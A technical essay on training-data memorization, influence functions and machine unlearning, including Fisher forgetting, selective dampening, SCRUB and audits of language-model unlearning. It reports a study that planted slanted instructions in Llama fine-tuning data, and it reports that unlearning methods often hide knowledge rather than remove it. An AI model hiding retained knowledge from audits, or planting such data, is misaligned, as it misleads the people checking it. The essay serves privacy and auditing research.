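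Estimating Feldman's measure takes thousands of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 32% of the examples had memorization values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so the memorized examples were useful on the whole even though some had wrong labels. A faster version, which retrained only the last layer on top of lower layers already trained on the full dataset, failed to detect memorized examples at all. Linearization avoids this particular problem because its starting weights are fixed before any training on the examples.

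### What a score says about a released network

Scores from two quite different architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, had a correlation of about 45%, so one set accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the other. Changing only the random starting weights of a ResNet-18's last layer gave a correlation of 36%. Much of a score therefore depends on the particular training run. That would make the scores a poor basis for paying the people who supplied the data, but it is tolerable for pruning, where scores from a network with one hidden layer worked almost as well for a network with two.

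A more serious obstacle to a privacy claim is that the score limits leakage only if someone actually adds the imagined noise. In the example with ten zeros and one 11, suppose an observer sees the mean with this noise added and has to guess whether a given number was in the data. If the number is equally likely to have been in or out, the best possible guess is right 76% of the time for the 11 and 53% for a zero. But the model's owner releases the exact mean, and an observer who knows the other numbers can then guess correctly every time in both cases.

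Averaging over ordinary test inputs can also understate how much a well-chosen query reveals about a training example. In *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from models trained with and without an example. The predictions differed most when the query was the example itself or something very close to it.

### Influence functions and training randomness

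Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. They estimate the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the loss and extrapolate to removing it:

w₋ᵢ − w ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the curvature of the average loss, both at the trained weights. For the single 11 among ten zeros, the formula predicts that the mean falls by 0.91, when it really falls by 1. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on a query gives a signed answer: this training sentence made that output more or less likely. Functional sample information gives only the average size of the change. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the signed version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

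The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum with invertible curvature, which is rarely true of neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that the estimates often match retraining poorly but closely approximate a different quantity that can still identify mislabeled examples. According to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), the estimates predict the effect of brief fine-tuning on a changed loss, not of retraining from scratch.

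The effect that attribution methods try to estimate can also vary between training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that retraining on the same subset can give different outputs, which adds noise to any check against retraining. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of two training images, and the influence score of one dropped sharply when it came later.

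Recent methods still compare training with and without an example, but most replace the imagined noise with the randomness of training. Ye and colleagues stay closest to functional sample information. They use the KL divergence between predictions and take the noise from a mathematical model of very wide networks with random weights. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) compare the distributions of outcomes from repeated training. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. It stays finite even when each distribution is a single point. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" because removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many runs.

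Panda and colleagues treat influence as a statistical test of whether training included the example. Their score μ is the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. For bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is μ²/2, so μ measures the same thing as sample information on a different scale, except that the noise now comes from the training run. They planted 50 slanted instructions about Joe Biden in the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Ranking by μ put more than 60% of them in the top fifth, compared with 44% for a method that compares only averages.

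In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead hold the randomness fixed and ask how one particular model would have differed if trained on other data. Harutyunyan and colleagues also fixed the seed, so this line of work addresses the same question without the noise.

### Groups of examples in language models

Standard influence functions score a group by adding up its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for each pair that measures how similarly the two examples affect the quantity of interest. For the two 11s, if that quantity is the squared change in the mean, the separate estimates add up to 1.17 nats and the pairwise term raises the total to 2.33, compared with a true value of 3.36. The remaining gap comes from masking, because the method still adds up the individual shifts. On six combinations of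 dataset and model, the new scores tracked the results of retraining without whole groups better than the standard scores did. When used to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, the method did best on five of seven tasks, while standard influence scores did worse than random choice.

How well these methods work for language models is still in doubt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model with the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, and another without them. For the test cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top.

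For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences showed the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a standard keyword search found every time, and at most 35% for facts. The measure for facts is strict. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France counts as a miss because it does not state the fact, though it may well have helped the model learn the answer. Such sentences made up most of the top ten for the models trained on Wikipedia.

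## How much remains after data are removed

A person who asks a company to delete their photographs may also want the photographs' influence on its networks removed. Retraining without the photographs would do that, but it means repeating the whole training run. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) looked for a way that takes less computation. Their method, scrubbing, changes the trained weights directly so that they no longer reveal the data to be deleted (the forget set), while the network still works on the rest (the retain set). They judge success by the comparison that underlies sample information, between training with the data and training without it.

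### A standard for forgetting

Deleting a class from a network's list of possible answers is not enough, because the earlier layers may still hold everything the network learned about that class. Under the definition of Golatkar and colleagues, scrubbing succeeds if the scrubbed weights have the same distribution as weights from a reference procedure that never used the forget set. The reference is usually retraining on the retain set Dᵣ, with some noise added at the end:

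KL( p(scrubbed weights | D) ‖ p(reference weights | Dᵣ) ) = 0

This requires only that the weights reveal nothing about the deleted photographs beyond what the retain set already does. For example, the weights may still reveal that a deleted portrait shows two eyes, because anyone who has seen the other portraits could guess that.

An attacker would normally compute something simpler from the weights, such as the network's confidence on a suspect image or how long the network takes to relearn that image. Golatkar and colleagues call any such calculation a readout. Many different weights can give the same readout, so a readout can lose information that distinguishes scrubbed networks from reference networks, but it cannot add any. The KL divergence between the readouts is therefore at most the KL divergence between the weights. The divergence between the weights, averaged over possible forget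 sets, also limits how many nats of information any readout can provide about any property of the deleted data. If this divergence is zero, nobody can tell better than by chance whether training included the forget set.

Setting every weight to zero would meet this standard but ruin the network. The method therefore minimizes the loss on the retain set plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the penalty on leftover information.

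### The bound, worked for one weight

The distribution of trained weights over all random seeds is out of reach for a deep network, so Golatkar and colleagues compare pairs of networks with the same seed. Training on all the data gives w, and training on the retain set gives w'. Scrubbing shifts w to h(w) and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance S. With the same noise around w', the formula for two shifted Gaussians gives

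KL ≤ ½ E[ (h(w) − w')ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(w) − w') ]

where E averages over seeds. The left side can be smaller because an attacker who doesn't know the seed sees the noise clouds of many seeds blended together, which makes the two cases harder to tell apart. Unlike with sample information, the owner really adds this noise before releasing the network, so the limit applies to what an attacker gets.

Suppose that training without the forget set would have changed a weight by 0.2, and that the loss on the retain set has a curvature of 99 with respect to that weight.

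| Distance from w' | Noise (standard deviation) | Bound | Best guess whether training used the data | Loss added by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 nats | right 84% of the time | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 nats | right 54% of the time | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 nats | right 54% of the time | 49.5 |

Shifting the weight to within 0.02 of its retrained value lowers the bound a hundredfold with the same amount of noise. Without the shift, reaching that bound requires ten times as much noise, which adds a hundred times as much loss.

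When the loss is quadratic and training has converged, one step gives the exact shift:

h(w) = w − B⁻¹ ∇Lᵣ(w)

where Lᵣ is the total loss on the retain set and B its curvature. Take the model that stores the mean of ten zeros and one 11. Its weight is 1, and with a loss of half the squared error on each number, the ten zeros give a slope of 10 and a curvature of 10. The step is therefore 10/10 = 1, and the weight lands on 0, as retraining would have it. (Influence functions fall short because they use the curvature of all eleven numbers.) A version of the step for training that stops early worked on a small logistic regression problem. Over 100 seeds, the scrubbed and retrained weights overlapped almost perfectly.

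### Fisher forgetting

For a deep network, B is too large to store, so Golatkar and colleagues replaced it with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats each weight separately. The diagonal was too crude for computing the shift but good enough for choosing the noise. Fisher forgetting therefore skips the shift and only adds noise, adding more to weights that hardly affect predictions on the retain set. The noise should mostly destroy weights that mattered only for the forget set. In theory, its best standard deviation is inversely proportional to the fourth root of a weight's Fisher value, though the square root worked better in their experiments.

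They tested the method on a small All-CNN, which they pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of ten celebrities. Pretraining keeps w and w' close together, but the bound then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

| Forget set | Test error before | Test error, retrained | Test error, scrubbed | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 14.4% | 14.6% | 19.8% | 33,400 nats |
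| One CIFAR-10 class | 14.4% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 458,100 nats |
| 100 photographs of one celebrity | 10.2% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 3,300 nats |
| All photographs of one celebrity | 10.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 13,200 nats |

Retraining without a whole class also raises the test error, because the test images still include that class. On the 100 CIFAR-10 images themselves, the original network made no errors, the retrained one was wrong on 19.3% and the scrubbed one on 23.3%. The scrubbed network's error rate on these images was therefore close to that of a network never trained on them, but it had also become noticeably worse at everything else.

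Methods that only change the outputs can look better than this. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned one network to raise its loss on a whole CIFAR-10 class. Its error on that class reached 100% and its overall test error was 20.2%, both close to the retrained network's. But when they trained it on the full data again, it relearned the class very quickly, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. Networks with Fisher noise took longer, closer to the time the retrained network needed. Fine-tuning on random labels made the network's predictions on the deleted images unusually uncertain, so those images were easier to pick out than before. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect.

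### Shifting a deep network first

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, linearized deep networks to find a usable shift in their weights. When a network has more weights than training examples, the weights can move in many directions without changing the loss, so the curvature matrix has no inverse and does not determine where training would have ended. They used the linearized network to determine this endpoint, and calculated the shift as the difference between its final weights when trained with and without the forget set.

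The formula starts from the gradients of the deleted examples and removes every component that would change the linearized predictions on the retain set. The resulting shift in the weights therefore changes the network's outputs on the deleted images but, to a first approximation, not on the retained ones. The linearized solution pointed in about the right direction but fell short of where SGD went, so the researchers rescaled it and then added Fisher noise to cover the remaining error.

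They trained on 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and deleted 25 images from one class. The shift brought the weights closer to the retrained ones, so the method needed less noise than Fisher forgetting. Errors on the remaining training images and the test set stayed close to those of the retrained network. They also ran a membership attack, which uses the network's confidence to infer whether an image was in the training data. It succeeded about as often on the scrubbed network as on the retrained one.

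In the same paper, Golatkar and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the weights, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit images and see the outputs. For the black-box attacker, they apply the Gaussian formula to the outputs, replacing the difference in weights with the difference in outputs, and the noise in the weights with the noise it causes in the outputs. At equal accuracy, the black-box bound for one query was orders of magnitude below the white-box bound. Much of the difference between the scrubbed and retrained weights lay in directions that hardly affect predictions, such as changing the weights attached to a corner pixel that is always black.

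This protection weakens as an attacker makes more queries. Querying the network with the deleted images also revealed more than querying it with unrelated ones. It is an open question whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights do.

The method's memory use also grows quickly, with the square of the product of the number of retained images and the number of classes. It has to store about 5.6 million numbers for the 475 images left in this experiment, and would have to store about 250 billion for the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

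### What the bounds certify

The yes-or-no answer to whether one image was in the training data contains at most ln 2, or 0.69, nats of information. The bound for the 100 CIFAR-10 images is 334 nats per image, so it doesn't rule out an attacker identifying every one of them.

The bound does rule out an attacker recovering 100 CIFAR-10 images in full. An uncompressed image takes about 17,000 nats, so even if compression made the images ten times smaller, 100 of them would need 170,000 nats, about five times the bound. This assumes the measured figure is typical, because Golatkar and colleagues computed each bound from a single seed rather than averaging over many.

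A high bound doesn't show that information remains, either. Suppose a weight varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1, and deleting the data moves it by 0.2 for any given seed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same-seed bound is 2 nats. But for an attacker who doesn't know the seed, the two distributions are wide and almost identical, and the true divergence is about 0.02 nats. The CIFAR-10 figures also include a term for the difference between the noise fitted to the scrubbed network and the noise fitted to the retrained one. This term can be positive even if the two networks have the same weights.

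The greater practical difficulty is that computing the bound requires w', which one can get only by retraining without the forget set. Scrubbing was supposed to avoid that retraining, and an owner who has done it can release the retrained network instead. The bound is useful for comparing scrubbing methods in research, but it can't be used to certify individual deletions. Readouts such as relearning time take less computation, but passing one is little evidence that a network will pass another. The network with 100% error on its deleted class passed the error test and failed the relearning test.

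*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection. Training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce nearly identical weights, because different batches can have nearly the same average gradient. A network's owner could therefore leave it unchanged and present a record of training without the deleted data that leads to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that only an audit of the procedure can show that a network has unlearned data.

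I think the objection defeats any proof that relies on one set of weights being close to another. It is weaker against the 2019 definition, which compares the distributions that two procedures produce. If particular weights are equally likely with and without the forget set, they are no evidence that training used it. But an outsider who receives one network can't check a distribution, so an audit is still needed.

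### Independent tests

In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) used Fisher forgetting to try to remove the influence of 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18. Accuracy on the retained data fell to 12.7%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, compared with 91.5% after retraining. Fisher forgetting also took 3,225 seconds, while retraining took 308. Adding less noise to the weights would have preserved more accuracy but left more information about the images.

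Selective Synaptic Dampening, by Foster and colleagues, keeps the Fisher matrix but adds no noise. It computes each weight's Fisher value on the forget set and on the full training data. If the first is more than a chosen multiple of the second, such as ten times, the method shrinks the weight in proportion to the ratio. Removing the class "rocket" from a network trained on CIFAR-100 changed only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on the other classes was 74.5%, compared with 72.8% for a network retrained without that class. A membership attack flagged 2.2% of the deleted images as training data, compared with 1.0% for the retrained network.

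The evidence for single images is weaker. On the 100 random CIFAR-10 images, the attack flagged 75.8% in the original network, 72.7% after dampening and 74.2% after retraining. Leaving the network unchanged would therefore have matched retraining almost as well as dampening did. The method also gives no bound on how much information remains.

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues kept the pretraining and small datasets of the original experiments and still found that Fisher forgetting took longer than retraining. They also tested the linearized method on a harder task. They swapped the labels of 100 images between two classes, trained a network on them, and tried to make it forget those images. The table gives the average number of test images that a ResNet still confused between the two classes.

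| Network | Confusions |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
| After Fisher forgetting | 79 |
| After linearized forgetting | 52 |
| After SCRUB, their own method | 20 |
| Retrained | 18 |

SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that the older methods fail because they assume the retrained weights are close to the original ones. That assumption is especially doubtful here, since the mislabeled images made up 20% of the training data, compared with 5% in the 2020 experiment. SCRUB has no guarantee either, and copying a network's confidence can have side effects. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that a student trained to match its teacher on retained examples can make those examples easier to identify.

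An upper bound can't show that information remains, but a lower bound can. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, obtain one by repeated guessing. In each run, they include a random half of some candidate batches in training, apply the unlearning method to that half, and then guess from the resulting network which batches it was. Correct guesses give a lower limit on ε, the largest log ratio between the probabilities of any outcome after unlearning and after retraining. (The KL divergence is an average of such log ratios, so it is never larger than ε.)

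The lower limits were very small for methods with formal guarantees but often exceeded 50 for methods without them, including one based on curvature. These limits apply to whole groups of batches rather than single images, and the auditor knows the starting weights and the order of the data. Still, the auditor's successful guesses show that some information remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues class Fisher scrubbing with the methods without formal guarantees.

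### Keeping removable data in separate weights

The group next trained networks from which data are easier to delete. In 2021, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, by Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, divided the weights into two sets. Core weights are trained in the usual way on data that nobody will ask to delete, such as a public image collection. User weights are trained on everything else and enter the network only through its linear approximation around the core weights. With squared error, the loss is quadratic in the user weights, so the exact shift from the first paper applies.

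They compute this shift by running SGD on a second, simpler loss, which avoids storing the curvature matrix. Each request needed only two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining. After they removed 10% of the training data from a ResNet-50 in ten steps, the network matched a retrained one on relearning time and on a membership attack. Before any deletion, its accuracy was comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on several image datasets. If all users want their data removed, the owner can set the user weights to zero.

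This design also weakens the circularity objection. Golatkar and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the number of SGD steps, the noise, the batch size, the number of weights and the share of data deleted, so it doesn't require a retrained network for comparison. However, this method can't remove anything in the core data. Golatkar and colleagues describe efficient removal from an ordinary deep network as unsolved.

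An older alternative, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate network on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The removal is exact, but the owner has to store and run several networks.

### Language models: removed or hidden?

Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive, even just to check whether unlearning worked, and the data to be forgotten may be scattered across its training text. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a definition close to the one for images. If Y is the answer to a question and U(w) is the weights after unlearning, the information is gone when I(U(w); Y) = 0. For example, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

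Deeb and Roger also fix a weakness of the relearning test. A model that quickly relearns a fact from examples of it may have kept the fact or may simply have learned it again. They therefore make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event does not teach a model the date of another, so any answer it recovers must have stayed in the weights.

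They applied three unlearning methods to Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts, one disturbs the model's activations on them, and one trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from the original training, such as the years of historical events, retraining restored accuracy on the fifth of them held out from retraining to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same process.

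The 88% recovery rate overstates how much information was still there, because the questions were multiple-choice and guessing earns some points. If the original model scored 70% and guessing gives 25%, an 88% recovery rate means the model kept about 81% of its accuracy above chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

Random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so little of the information was probably left. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining.

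Failing this test is strong evidence that information remains, but passing it is weaker evidence that the information is gone. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass, because recovering some facts would not expose the others. In a deliberately difficult case, Deeb and Roger hid particular birthdays while training the model to keep answering questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%.

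Some newer methods don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning for language models that act as agents, includes methods that alter the input, filter the model's reasoning or edit its activations while it runs. These methods preserve the model's general abilities, but by the 2019 standard they remove nothing, because anyone who obtains the weights has the same information as before.
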